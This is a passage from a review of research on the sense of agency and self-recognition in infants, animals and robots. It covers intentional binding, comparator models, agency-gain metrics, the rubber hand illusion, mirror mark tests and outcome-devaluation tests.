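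These results make binding hard to use as a test of agency, because a child can show it for events that someone or something else caused. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* holds that binding requires both causality and intention, which is hard to reconcile with the lever result. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* proposes that intention strengthens binding, whoever the agent is. That fits the difference between the experimenter and the signal, but it doesn't explain why the participants' own presses had an even larger effect.

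Binding may not depend on the forward model either. Desantis and colleagues reasoned that if predicting a specific tone makes it seem earlier, binding should be stronger when people know which tone is coming. In their first experiment, with 24 adults, each of two keys either always produced its own tone or produced one of two tones at random. In the second, with 32 adults, the tone sometimes differed from the one participants had learned to expect. Being able to predict the tone from the action did not affect how much its perceived time shifted.

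This is good evidence against the idea that binding requires a detailed prediction of the effect. It doesn't rule out prediction altogether, since participants always knew that some tone would follow, and roughly when. A forward model that predicted only the timing could still produce the shift. Desantis and colleagues also cite a result in favour of prediction, in which magnetic stimulation of a brain region associated with prediction disrupted the perceived time of the tone but not of the action. Their own experiments measured only the tone's shift, so they don't show what causes the shift in the perceived time of the action.

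Binding has no clear counterpart in a robot. *Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) suggests that researchers could compare robots with humans only indirectly, by looking at processing time and computational complexity. A robot normally records when it sent a command and when a sound arrived, and an engineer could shorten the recorded interval by changing one line of code. The robot would then reproduce the human error without whatever causes it in humans.

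### Robots that predict their own arms and motors

Roboticists have mostly used prediction and prediction errors to tell self-caused sensations from others. In an early study, Michel, Gold and Scassellati had a humanoid robot move its arm at random within view of its camera. The robot learned the usual delay between a command and the resulting motion on camera, which it could then use to identify its own body parts. This method requires very little knowledge of the body, since the robot doesn't have to predict what its arm looks like.

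Later robots do make that prediction. Lang, Schillaci and Hafner used Nao, a small humanoid robot, and trained a neural network to predict its camera image from its arm position and the command it was about to carry out. Hafner and colleagues report that prediction errors in this and a related study could help distinguish what the robot caused from what others caused. If Nao moves its own arm, the image should be close to the prediction, whereas someone else's arm appears where the network predicted none. In a visual version of sensory attenuation, the robot also used its predictions to remove its own arm from the image, so that the object behind it stood out.

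Other robots do the same with sound. A robot's motors make noise, known as ego-noise, that can mask external sounds. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues describe studies by Schillaci's group in which a robot predicted this noise and filtered it out, which made external sounds more prominent. In related work described by Hafner and colleagues, a two-wheeled robot had several forward models, each trained on the noise of a different movement pattern. The robot could identify its current pattern by finding the model with the lowest error.

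A mismatch can be misleading, as another experiment with the same robot shows. When the researchers put a ramp in its path, its prediction errors rose as it drove over the slope. The robot had detected a change in the world, but it was still making the noise itself. If it applied the comparator rule strictly, it would attribute its own motor noise to something else. Hafner and colleagues count this experiment as a success, which it is as a test of ramp detection.

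A match can be misleading too. If a second robot of the same model carries out the same commands at the same moment, its noise will match the first robot's prediction, so the rule will label the noise as self-caused. In another experiment from the same group, a robot listened to motor noise played through a loudspeaker and worked out commands similar to those that had produced it. The researchers could use such recordings as a control by playing a robot the noise it expects while its motors are disconnected. If the robot still labels the noise as its own, it is detecting a match regardless of whether it caused the noise.

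### A score for the self

Hafner and colleagues propose measuring how much of a self an artificial agent has by its prediction error. As a first approximation, the better the agent predicts the effects of its own actions, the stronger its sense of agency and body ownership. They call the region of movements and sensations that an agent can predict this way its self-manifold. Its boundary would shift as the agent grows or learns new skills, and the amount of error allowed would depend on the situation. They want to use the metric to compare two agents, or one agent at two different times.

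Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation ignores how errors change over time, and they restrict it to actions that affect the space immediately around the agent. They leave open how to deal with timing, which senses to include and how to combine them. The proposal does not separate agency from ownership, because low error counts towards both. They also say that the field is far from establishing whether artificial agents can have subjective experiences.

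A robot that barely moves will predict the effects of its actions almost perfectly, while one learning to juggle will make large errors. Scoring robots by low error would therefore rank the first one higher, though the juggler seems to have more agency. The metric also applies only to the effects of the robot's own actions, so someone has to identify those effects before calculating the score. If an experimenter does this, the score doesn't show that the robot can tell which effects are its own.

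### Agency gain

*From Prediction to Self* avoids part of this problem by measuring how much the command improves a prediction, instead of how good the prediction is. It is a preprint from June 2026 by Evan Ye, an independent researcher, and gives no sign of having been through peer review. Ye's network receives four fluctuating signals and predicts their next values. Its action changes one of the signals. To measure the effect of knowing the action, Ye attaches two predictors to the network's internal state and gives only one of them the action as an additional input:

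agency gain = error of the action-blind predictor − error of the action-aware predictor

If the action-blind predictor has an error of 4.2 and the action-aware one an error of 0.3, the agency gain is 3.9. Dividing this gain by the action-blind error gives 0.93, so knowing the action removes 93% of the error. If the action had no effect on the signals, both errors would be about the same and the gain would be close to zero, however accurate the predictions were.

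*From Prediction to Self* calls the result of a separate experiment decisive. Ye added a training signal that pushed the network to encode whether it was currently acting. In a control network, Ye replaced the action with random noise that had the same mean, variance and correlation over time but did not depend on the network's state. With the extra signal, a classifier could tell whether the network was acting with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 91.9% in the control. Ye then removed the signal and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was 94.9% in the first network but only 53.9% in the control, which is near chance. Ye concludes that a network maintains a representation of itself only while the representation helps it predict.

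The design doesn't support that explanation well. Ye froze all the networks' parameters for those 5,000 steps, and a training signal can affect a network only by changing its parameters, so removing the signal can't have caused the control's encoding to decay. The control's classifier may have scored well earlier only because training kept adjusting it to the most recent examples. The first network had an easier task, since Ye notes that the current observation still carried information about whether it was acting. The difference between 94.9% and 53.9% may be real, but it needs a different explanation, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

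Ye's main theoretical claim is that a system can use its own action in prediction without encoding it in a readable form, which Ye calls the encoding gap. The network compensated for its actions, but in the 50 steps after it stopped acting, a simple decoder detected its recent action only 12.3% of the time. When the network received an extra input that tracked its recent actions, the figure rose to 56.5%.

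The distinction is useful, and something like it appears in children, who adjust their sucking to a sound at two months but can't report much about their own agency until years later. However, the experiment compares the use of a current action with the memory of a past one. In this setup an action affects the signal immediately, so the network gains little from remembering it. The improvement isn't surprising either. The extra input fades by 5% a step, so about 8% remains after 50 steps, and the decoder may only be detecting that remainder.

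The paper also claims that four conditions are sufficient for a system to separate itself from the world, and that they build on one another in order:

1. an internal state that persists over time
2. actions that affect what the system senses
3. feedback about its own actions
4. learning to perceive before learning to act.

Ye chose the order in which to add these conditions, so the network did not develop through the stages on its own. Ye directly compares schedules only for the fourth condition. Learning to perceive first gave the best result, with the decoder detecting recent action 66.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the best of three networks that learned to perceive and act together. These figures come from single runs, and Ye acknowledges that learning both together can work. Ye also compares the order to infancy, where stable perception comes months before intentional movement.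 However, Georgie and colleagues cite studies of foetuses in which movements already become more direct from 22 weeks, depending on their goal, which doesn't fit easily with that comparison.

### An ordinary controller passes

A baseline system shows how little a positive agency gain requires. Consider a program that controls a motor. At each step it sends a random command *a*, with an average of zero and a variance of 0.975. The motor's speed changes by 2*a*, plus some noise with a variance of 0.3. A predictor that doesn't know the command can do no better than predict no change, while one that knows it predicts a change of 2*a*. Their average squared errors are:

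action-blind error = 2² × 0.975 + 0.3 = 4.2

action-aware error = 0.3

These are the errors in the earlier example, so the gain is again 3.9, or 93%. The action-aware predictor only has to double a number. The program doesn't need to represent the command as its own. An engineer could get the same gain by feeding the predictor a log of another machine's commands, if those commands moved the motor.

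Ye anticipates part of this objection. Knowing the network's actions removed 98.8% of the prediction error when the actions were random, but only 80.7% after the network had learned to choose them. Ye therefore adds a second test, which replaces the action-aware predictor's action input with zero and measures how much its error grows. The error did not grow in the random phase (a ratio of 0.95) but grew about 17-fold after training. For Ye, a system has agency over a signal if it has a positive gain and passes this second test.

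But the motor program passes both tests. Setting the action-aware predictor's command input to zero raises its error from 0.3 to 4.2, a 14-fold increase, because it then does no better than the action-blind predictor. The paper also explains that the ratio was low in the random phase because the untrained network produced almost no action during the test, even though the predictor had already learned to use the action. The second test therefore depends heavily on how large the actions are. Some networks stuck on one constant action had an average ratio of about 141, although knowing their action barely improved prediction.

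Agency gain can also miss real control. A constant action doesn't raise the score, because the action-blind predictor learns to predict its effects without receiving the action as input. A robot holding a door shut against the wind would score close to zero if it pushed with constant force. The same applies to a system that always does the same thing in the same state, provided the action-blind predictor can infer the action from that state. In Ye's main measurements, the network chose whichever of four candidate actions made the two predictors' outputs differ most, which favours a high score.

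Ye uses "agency" for a system's capacity to influence what it observes, and makes no claims about consciousness. The motor program has agency by that definition, so the measure isn't wrong to count it. It measures how much information an action carries about what happens next, beyond what the system's state provides.

### Why a match may not be enough

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues argue more generally against inferring a sense of agency from a successful comparison. They define the sense of agency as "the feeling that my action caused an event in the outside world", which requires a causal model, as in the infant study by Zaadnoordijk and Hunnius. They ask whether a comparator alone could provide one.

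The comparator might only sort sensations into two categories, as the robots do with sounds. A system can label a sound "self" and filter it out without representing any action, just as a spam filter sorts emails without representing who wrote them. Alternatively, the comparator might represent the predicted and received sensations as equal. But equality, unlike causation, has no direction, so knowing that two sensations are the same doesn't amount to knowing that one's own action caused one of them.

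The argument is compatible with adults using a comparator. An adult already understands causes and has a concept of self, so a match may be all the adult still needs to feel responsible for an event. Researchers can assume these other abilities in adults but not in an infant or a robot, where their presence is part of what is being tested. Even if a comparator were necessary for a sense of agency, finding one would not show that the other abilities were present.

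Some researchers doubt that prediction is necessary. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, distinguish the sense of agency for one's movements from the sense of agency for events in the environment. They argue that a simpler model based on the motor signal explains the sense of agency for movements equally well. If they are right, a robot could register a movement as its own without predicting anything. According to the theory of apparent mental causation, described in *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*, people instead infer their agency. They feel that they caused an action if they intended it beforehand, the action fits the intention, and nothing else seems to explain it.

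Carruthers (2010) defends the comparator model in *The case for the comparator model*, proposing that the sense of agency arises when the brain represents the predicted and actual sensations as matching. If an external force moves the arm, there is no prediction or a different one, so the feeling doesn't arise. *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) replies to critics who had used the case of a patient known as G.L. against the model, arguing that her case supports it. Both papers address whether the model explains human experience, and both predate the argument by Zaadnoordijk and colleagues. Even if their defences succeed, they don't show that a comparator would be enough in a system that lacks an adult's other abilities.

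Butz and colleagues come closer to an answer with a double comparator. The first comparator handles prediction errors in movement and sensation. The second monitors how well predictions fit over time, including their timing and uncertainty, and builds up evidence about whether the body and the action are the agent's own. Separately, they say that a robot must establish causality between its body and external cues. But a monitor that only accumulates matches would still fail when the second robot moved in step with the first. To find out which of them was making the noise, the first robot would have to pause and listen, much as infants may learn from their pauses with the mobile.

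## Recognising one's own body: the rubber hand and the mirror

People usually know which hands and which face are their own, even when they are sitting still. Psychologists study this knowledge with the rubber hand illusion, which makes adults feel that a fake hand is part of their body, and the mark test, which checks whether a child recognises the face in a mirror as their own. Roboticists have reproduced parts of both.

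### The rubber hand illusion

Botvinick and Cohen described the rubber hand illusion in 1998. A participant hides one hand behind a screen and looks at a rubber hand, while an experimenter strokes both hands at the same time. Within a minute, most participants start to feel the touch on the rubber hand, and it may begin to feel like their own. When asked to point to their hidden hand, they point too close to the rubber hand. Psychologists call this error proprioceptive drift, after proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Georgie and colleagues add that people react with fear when someone threatens the rubber hand.

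The usual explanation is that a person sees a touch in one place and feels it in another, and the brain reduces the conflict by revising its estimate of where the hand is. This happens only if the seen and felt touches could plausibly be the same touch. *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (2023) cites studies in which most people did not experience the illusion when the strokes were more than 300 or 500 milliseconds apart.

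The participant has to keep still in this version, because the illusion collapses at once if she moves a finger and the rubber finger doesn't follow. In the active version, the fake hand copies her movements, so she may feel both that it belongs to her and that she controls it. Experimenters can then try to change one feeling without the other, for example by moving her finger and the fake finger together. She still sees and feels matching movements, which supports ownership, but she didn't start them. Butz and colleagues note that the sense of agency is greatly reduced or absent when someone else moves a person's arm.

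The feelings of agency and ownership don't separate completely, however. Georgie and colleagues describe experiments by Ma and Hommel in which people came to feel that a virtual balloon was part of their body when its size changed in step with their actions. Controlling an object made people more inclined to feel that they owned it, which supports de Haan and de Bruin's objection that agency and ownership influence each other.

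### A robot arm that misjudges its position

Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues (2018), in *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection*, ran the passive version on 20 people and a robot arm. The people kept their right hand in one place while the rubber hand lay 15 to 40 cm away. Before and after the stroking, they marked on a screen where they felt their index finger was. They also rated ten statements about the experience from −100 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement).

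The participants' estimates drifted towards the rubber hand by 13 to 15 mm on average when it was 15, 20 or 25 cm away. At the three larger distances, the average drift was 4 to 8 mm, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The average over the three closest distances was clearly above zero, but the estimates varied so much that no single distance gave a significant result after correction for multiple tests.

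The robot had a camera on its head, sensors in three joints and 117 artificial skin cells on its forearm. It first learned a forward model that predicted from its joint angles where its hand would appear in the camera image. The researchers then covered the arm and touched it in time with a visible fake arm. The program continually adjusted its estimate of the robot's posture to reduce the difference between its predictions and what the robot sensed, and the estimate moved towards the fake arm. As in the human participants, the drift was clear at short distances and vanished at longer ones.

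The resemblance is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rule for combining sight and touch by hand. In simplified form, it is:

influence of a seen touch = touch × e^(−*b*₁*d*²) × e^(−*b*₂*δ*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the robot's expected hand position and the fake hand, and *δ* is the time lag between the seen and felt touches. Hinz and colleagues tuned the rule to their human data, so the robot's drift fades with distance partly because of that tuning. The rule also builds in the need for synchrony. If *δ* is in seconds, their value of 25 for *b*₂ means that a half-second lag reduces the influence of a seen touch to about 0.2% of its value with no lag.

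The robot's drift was much larger when the fake hand was only 10 cm away. This was the one result the researchers could not have copied from their participants, because their apparatus for people didn't allow distances below 15 cm. They left it as a prediction for later experiments.

The robot in *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* reproduced more of the human pattern. Its drift disappeared when the touches were 500 milliseconds apart, when the visible hand looked completely different from its own, or when a similar-looking hand was more than 21 degrees out of place.

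### Drift without ownership

As in earlier studies, Hinz and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's drift and their reports of the illusion. Their sample was small, and many participants said they had used visual landmarks to find their hands. But the drift shrank as the rubber hand moved away, while the average illusion score stayed between 20 and 35 at every distance.

A positive illusion score doesn't show that participants felt they owned the rubber hand. The researchers calculated the score by subtracting the average rating of seven control statements from the average rating of three statements about the illusion. Participants slightly disagreed with one of those three, "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand", giving it an average rating of about −5. They agreed more with a control statement that the two hands seemed to lie closer together.

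Hinz and colleagues suggest that drift comes from an unconscious process, whereas people are aware of the illusion. If so, their model may explain the drift but not ownership.

A very simple baseline system also drifts. Suppose that a program has two readings of a hand's position, 0 cm from the joint sensors and 15 cm from a camera, and that the camera reading has nine times the variance. The standard way to combine them is to weight each reading by the inverse of its variance, which gives the camera a tenth of the total weight:

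estimated position = 0.9 × 0 cm + 0.1 × 15 cm = 1.5 cm

The program's drift is about as large as the average human drift at that distance, but nothing in the program marks a hand as its own. Drift in a robot shows that the robot combines information from its senses, which many machines do.

Butz and colleagues point to a more promising measure, the probability that a seen touch and a felt touch have the same cause. Some models of the illusion calculate this probability, and it has matched people's ratings of ownership. Researchers could read it directly from a robot's program to test whether the robot attributes what it sees to its own body. But a correlation with human ratings wouldn't show that the robot feels any ownership.

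Neither robot experiment tests agency, since the robots only received touches. For this reason, Georgie and colleagues suggest running the active version on a robot. Butz and colleagues propose a related test based on an experiment in which people move a dot on a screen with a stylus. People perceive the dot and their hand as closer together than they are, and their sense of agency falls when the dot moves opposite to the hand. Researchers could shift a dot that a robot controls and measure whether the robot misjudges the position of its own hand.

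### The mark test in children

Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test for chimpanzees in 1970, and Beulah Amsterdam independently developed a version for infants, published in 1972. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes both. In the infant version, the mother secretly puts a spot of rouge beside the child's nose and places the child in front of a mirror. The child passes if it touches the spot, turns its head to look at its nose, points to itself or says who it is. Gallup put dye on an eyebrow and an ear of each chimpanzee while it was unconscious, then checked whether it touched the marks more often with a mirror than without one.

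Amsterdam found that 65% of children aged 20 to 24 months recognised themselves. Lewis and Brooks-Gunn reported a similar progression in 1979. None of their infants aged 9 to 12 months touched the mark, compared with about a quarter at 18 months and roughly 70% at 21 to 24 months.

According to Hoffmann and colleagues, a child who passes the mirror test by touching the mark does so in three steps. The child identifies the face in the mirror as its own, notices that the mark doesn't belong there, and reaches for the mark on its own face. The child can take the first step in two ways. It may recognise its appearance, which relies on knowledge of the body, or it may notice that the image moves whenever it does, which is closer to the sense of agency.

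A child might also reach for the mark without taking the first step, by seeing another child with a red nose and checking whether its own nose is red too. Hoffmann and colleagues say that this shouldn't count as a pass and that experimenters need to control for it.

### When healthy children don't touch the mark

The ages above come mostly from children in Western countries. *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition* (Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues, 2011) reports a simplified mark test given to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years. Very few spontaneously tried to touch or remove the mark. The study also included 133 children aged three to four and a half in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru. In several of the non-Western places studied, almost no children reached for the mark.

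These children probably did have a concept of themselves. The Psychologist reports two of the researchers' other explanations: the children may have had less experience with mirrors, and their upbringing may have put less emphasis on initiative. A child who sees a mark on its face may also wait to find out whether the adult who put it there wants it left alone.

Kärtner and colleagues found in 2012 that toddlers in German and Indian cities passed the mirror test more often than toddlers in rural India and Cameroon, so the difference isn't simply between Western and non-Western countries. In a later study described in The Psychologist, Josephine Ross and colleagues tested 86 children aged 15 to 18 months in Zambia, Scotland and Turkey. The Zambian children did best on a more physical and social test of self-awareness, which suggests that the mirror test can underestimate self-awareness in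 children raised differently.

Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a child or a machine doesn't recognise itself. A robot might identify its reflection and detect the mark but have no programmed reason to touch it. Rewarding the robot for touching marks would give it a reason, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a subject trained with rewards may learn to reach without first recognising itself.

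### Robots that recognise their movements

The earliest robot mirror tests mostly used the timing of movements. Michel, Gold and Scassellati, for example, used the delay between a robot's commands and the motion on its camera. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (2007), Gold and Scassellati instead compared three explanations for every moving object: that it was the robot, another living thing, or something inanimate.

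Their robot, Nico, watched its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. It learned that the arm appeared to move 73% of the time when its motors were running and 11% of the time when they weren't, while inanimate objects appeared to move only 2% of the time. The researchers had also set starting probabilities of 0.1 for "self" and 0.8 for "inanimate". Suppose that Nico sees an object move once while its motors are running. The scores for these two explanations are then:

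self: 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073

inanimate: 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016

The odds already favour "self" by more than four to one. To test whether the movement came from another living thing, Nico used the same probabilities but had to estimate when the other's "motors" were running. A person whose movements didn't match the activity of Nico's own motors therefore soon fitted this explanation better than "self".

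The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times. Nico classified its reflection as "self" every time, usually after one complete arm movement, and always classified an experimenter as another living thing, even when the experimenter was juggling. Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot* quotes Scassellati calling the method "this dumb simple algorithm".

In *Robot self/other distinction* (Lanillos, Pages and Cheng, 2020), a robot called TIAGo predicted where its hand would appear as well as when it would move. TIAGo waved its arm in front of a mirror at irregular intervals and learned, in up to 20 seconds, to predict the position of the reflected hand from its seven joint angles. It then counted accurate predictions as evidence that the image was itself and large errors as evidence against.

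TIAGo recognised its reflection in all 100 trials, ten from each of ten positions. It never mistook a similar robot, or a person trying to copy its movements, for itself, because it treated even small delays as evidence that the movements were not its own. Lanillos and colleagues say that it would mistake a perfectly synchronised robot for itself, which is the same weakness that the comparator rule has with motor noise. They compare this to people, who would also feel in control of an arm that always moved exactly as they intended.

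*BrainCog* (2022) describes a harder version, in which three identical robots move their arms at random in front of the same mirror. Because they look the same, each robot has to find its own image by comparing the movements it sees with the one it predicted. However, none of these robots had to notice or touch a mark.

### The robot that reaches for a sticker

Hoffmann and colleagues added those two steps with a Nao robot. They trained a neural network on 800 images of the robot's reflection to predict what the robot's face should look like at different head angles. When the researchers put a sticker on the face, the image differed from the prediction at that spot.

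Other parts of the face also differ from the prediction, especially the eyes, which the network predicts poorly. The program therefore takes into account how large the error at each pixel usually is and how much it varies:

surprise = (current error − usual error) / variance of the error

In a made-up example, a pixel near the eye has a usual error of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, so an error of 0.3 gives a surprise of 2.5. A pixel on the cheek has a usual error of 0.02 and a variance of 0.001, so an error of 0.1 gives a surprise of 80. The smaller error stands out more because the cheek is usually easy to predict. Without this correction, large parts of the face looked surprising and the program couldn't isolate the sticker properly.

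The program then looked up which arm posture would bring the hand to the most surprising region. The researchers had taught it these postures by moving the robot's arm and head by hand. After training, Nao reached for stickers of different colours and sizes, and a second Nao with a very different face did the same after its own training.

The robots in these three studies learned different things, and their designers supplied the rest:

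| Study and robot | What the robot learned | What the designers built in or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and Scassellati, Nico | How often it sees motion when its motors are running or still | The three explanations, and a way of finding moving objects |
| Lanillos and colleagues, TIAGo | Where its reflected hand appears for each arm posture | A classifier, trained beforehand, for motion its arm could have caused; a rule for adding up evidence |
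| Hoffmann and colleagues, Nao | What its face looks like, and which posture goes with each mark position | That the face in the mirror is its own, and that a surprising region triggers a reach |

Nao passes a version of the mark test without recognising itself in the mirror, because its program does not check whose face it is looking at. A simple control would show this. If the researchers replaced the mirror with a clear window and put an identical Nao with a sticker on its face on the other side, the first robot would probably reach for its own clean face, provided the other robot held its head at the same angle.

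Newer work requires systems to work out more for themselves. In the simulated mirror test in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025), an agent enters a room with a randomly placed mirror and has to detect its own body and its reflection among other objects. *MirrorBench* (2026) applies the mirror test to AI models that process images and text. It criticises earlier robot studies for simplifying the test or giving the robots too much prior knowledge, and at its higher levels it withholds explicit prior knowledge from the models. Yet when Butz and colleagues reviewed research on robotic selves in 2026, their main examples of the rubber hand and mirror tests were still the studies by Hinz, Lanillos and Hoffmann from 2018 and 2020.

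### Can a designed pass show anything?

One objection to all these robots is that an engineer can make a robot touch a mark without giving it any concept of itself. In a 2015 passage that Lanillos and colleagues quote, Anderson and Gallup similarly argued that programming or training a system to reproduce features of self-recognition doesn't mean that its mechanisms are "the same, similar, or even remotely related".

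Lanillos and colleagues largely accept this. They say it is debatable whether robots recognise themselves as chimpanzees do, and that robots still can't pass the original test. They aimed to show which unconscious processes could support self-recognition. Gold and Scassellati make a stronger reply. Some psychologists had argued that recognising oneself in a mirror requires an understanding of other minds. Nico had no such understanding but still classified its reflection correctly, so at least that part of the task doesn't require understanding other minds.

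Gold and Scassellati also doubt that the missing steps are especially demanding. They cite a 1981 experiment in which pigeons, after training, used a mirror to find blue dots on their bodies that they couldn't otherwise see. If Gold and Scassellati are right, the mark test may measure how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback, which would make it weaker evidence of a self-concept in children as well as in robots.

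This reply works only for the steps that a robot carries out itself. Nico's success shows that matching movement to motor activity is enough to classify a reflection. Comparing a face with a learned prediction was enough for Nao to find a sticker, but this doesn't explain how a system identifies the face as its own, because the researchers assumed that step. Children may also pass the test differently, since they take nearly two years to do so, while Nico learned what it needed in four minutes. Gold and Scassellati suggest that children may be learning a far more complex model of their bodies.

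Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend studying how children and animals reach for the mark, not just whether they pass. Experimenters could track where a child looks, whether it first reaches for the wrong side of its face, and whether it uses touch to correct a poor first attempt. They could also use distorting mirrors to test whether the reflection guides the child's hand. The same measurements would make it harder for a robot to pass with a stored list of arm postures, since it would also have to reach the way children do.

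### Body knowledge or agency

Whether self-recognition bears on agency depends on how a system does it. A completely paralysed person can still recognise her face in a mirror, and Nao finds a sticker by comparing its face with a learned image. Both rely on knowledge of what the body looks like. Nico and TIAGo, by contrast, rely on the link between their movements and what they see. Their tests bear on agency in a limited sense, because they check whether a system detects that an image moves when the system itself moves.

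A robot could pass every mirror test described here without wanting anything or having a reason to move its arm. Nico swept its arm to random positions, and TIAGo waved because its designers programmed it to. Butz and colleagues likewise say that agency goes beyond movement cues and the mirror experiment, and that it may arise when goal-directed actions have the results the agent anticipated.

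## Acting for a goal and knowing what one intended

An infant can discover by accident that kicking moves a mobile, and then kick more. To act for a goal, the infant also has to want a particular result and choose an action because it produces that result. Piaget dated this ability to about eight months, at the start of his fourth sensorimotor stage, when his children went from repeating actions that happened to produce something interesting, as they had in the third stage, to pushing obstacles aside to get a toy.

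### A means to an end

In later experiments, the age at which infants show means-end behaviour varies with the task. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reports early signs at five to six months, when infants select a lever to get an effect. At seven months they pull a cloth to bring an object within reach. Yet some children of 16 to 20 months can't work out which string to pull to get a toy.

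An infant who pulls a cloth with a toy on it may want the toy or may just enjoy pulling cloths. An experimenter can test this by putting the toy beside the cloth, since an infant who wants the toy should then pull less.

Even reaching for a toy may partly repeat what worked before. *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* describes a classic experiment in which an experimenter hides a toy at place A while an infant watches, and the infant then reaches for it. After six such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. Infants of about seven to ten months typically reach for A again. They may still want the toy, but their last few reaches influence where they reach more than what they have just seen does.

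A machine can similarly appear to use a means to an end. Suppose an engineer rewards a robot for removing a barrier and then grasping a toy, until it reliably does both in order. The robot might go on removing barriers when there is no toy behind them. To find out whether the toy affects the robot's behaviour, the engineer has to change the toy's value and see whether the behaviour changes.

### When the cartoon gets boring

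Outcome devaluation tests whether an agent stops performing an action once it no longer wants the result. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a different food for free. Away from the lever, they then made each rat averse to one of the two foods. When the rats were tested with a lever that no longer delivered food, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than those averse to the free food.

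Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe a version for young children that Klossek, Russell and Dickinson had published in 2008. The children touched icons on a screen, and different icons played clips from different cartoons. The researchers then showed one cartoon repeatedly, so that the children lost interest in it, and let them touch the icons again with the clips switched off. To do well, a child had to remember which icon had played which cartoon and combine that memory with her current preference.

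Jacquey and colleagues divided the children into three age groups, 16 to 27, 27 to 37 and 37 to 48 months. The two older groups favoured the icon for the less familiar cartoon, but the youngest group did not. The youngest children had probably got bored with the more familiar cartoon too, because in a separate check with the clips switched on, children from 18 months upwards chose the icon that played the less familiar one.

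A second study, with children of 14, 19 and 24 months, also found no sign that children under two act more often when an action gets them something they want. But ten-month-olds who have learned that a button plays a video anticipate the video when they press the button. Children therefore seem able to predict the result of an action long before that prediction, together with what they currently want, determines whether they act.

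This puts goal-directed action more than a year later than Piaget did. The difference may be partly because an infant pulling a cloth can see the toy, whereas a child in the devaluation test has to remember a cartoon that isn't playing. The later age may therefore reflect the test's demands on memory as much as when children begin to act for goals.

In the 2011 study, Klossek and colleagues tested whether the type of training matters, using 42 three- to four-year-olds in two groups of 21. One group saw both icons on every training trial and could choose between them, while the other saw one icon at a time. Both groups earned about ten 11-second clips from each cartoon. The researchers then showed three clips from one cartoon five times each, and gave the children a minute with icons that no longer worked.

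The children who had been free to choose touched the icon for the repeated cartoon less than the icon for the fresher one, while those who had seen one icon at a time touched both at similar rates. Both groups touched the icon for the fresher cartoon about equally often (0.35 and 0.32 times a second), so the second group wasn't simply confused by seeing two icons together. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, but experiments with rats had found the same pattern.

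One explanation is that choosing teaches a child what happens when she doesn't act. Whenever she touches the left icon, she also sees that the right icon's cartoon doesn't play. The infants in Sloan and Kelso's study may have learned something similar from their pauses with the mobile.

Failing the test doesn't mean that a child or an animal can't act for goals. Rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses responded to devaluation, while rats that had earned it with 500 did not, and extended practice has a similar effect on adult humans. People who pass also don't necessarily stop responding for the devalued outcome. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* reports an experiment in which 58 participants made an average of 261 responses for the devalued outcome and 354 for the other, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a machine stop completely.

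### Two programs and a lever

One explanation that Klossek and colleagues consider comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), who distinguished two ways of calculating an action's value. Each can be written as a short program. Suppose both programs have learned to press a lever for food, and press it whenever the value they calculate for a press exceeds 0.1, the threshold set by the effort of pressing.

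The caching program stores a single number for the lever, a running average of how rewarding its presses have been. After a run of successful presses, this number is 1.0. The program does not record what the reward was.

The look-ahead program stores the chance that a press will produce food, which is 0.9, and keeps a separate figure for what food is worth at the moment. It multiplies the two each time it has to decide:

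value of pressing while food is worth 1 = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

value of pressing once food is worthless = 0.9 × 0 = 0

When the experimenter makes the food worthless, the look-ahead program immediately stops pressing the lever, but the caching program keeps pressing because it still has a value of 1.0 stored for the lever.

The caching program will eventually stop pressing if it keeps learning during the test. Suppose that every press without a reward lowers the stored number by 10%. After 22 presses, the number drops below 0.1 and the program stops. It would also stop pressing a second lever whose food was still good, because neither lever delivers anything during the test. Experimenters therefore compare two actions and look for a difference from the start. They also have to withhold the food, because if the levers still worked, the program would learn from each press which of them now gave worthless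 food, and would eventually seem to pass.

A caching program can pass even a properly run test if it also senses whether its food store is full and has practised pressing the lever both when the store was full and when it was empty. It will have stored a value of 1.0 for pressing when the store is empty and 0 for pressing when it is full. If the experimenter devalues the food by filling the store, the program stops pressing, although it still has no record that the lever produces food. The experimenter should therefore devalue the outcome in a way the system did not encounter in training.

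*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour by two tests, devaluation and contingency degradation. In the latter, the experimenter starts giving the animal the same food whether or not it presses, and the animal presses less. The look-ahead program would fail. Food still follows 90% of its presses and is still worth 1, so the program still values a press at 0.9. To pass, it has to subtract the chance of getting food without pressing:

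value of pressing = (0.9 − 0.9) × 1 = 0

With this subtraction, the program tracks what difference its own action makes, and an infant has to learn the same thing about the mobile. A machine that passes both tests is therefore more interesting than one that passes only the devaluation test.

### Does looking ahead make a program an agent?

Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024) that programs which learn from rewards meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which also use a model of their environment to search ahead can, in a sense, act for reasons. On this view, both lever programs could count as minimal agents, but only the look-ahead program presses the lever because pressing brings food and food is worth having.

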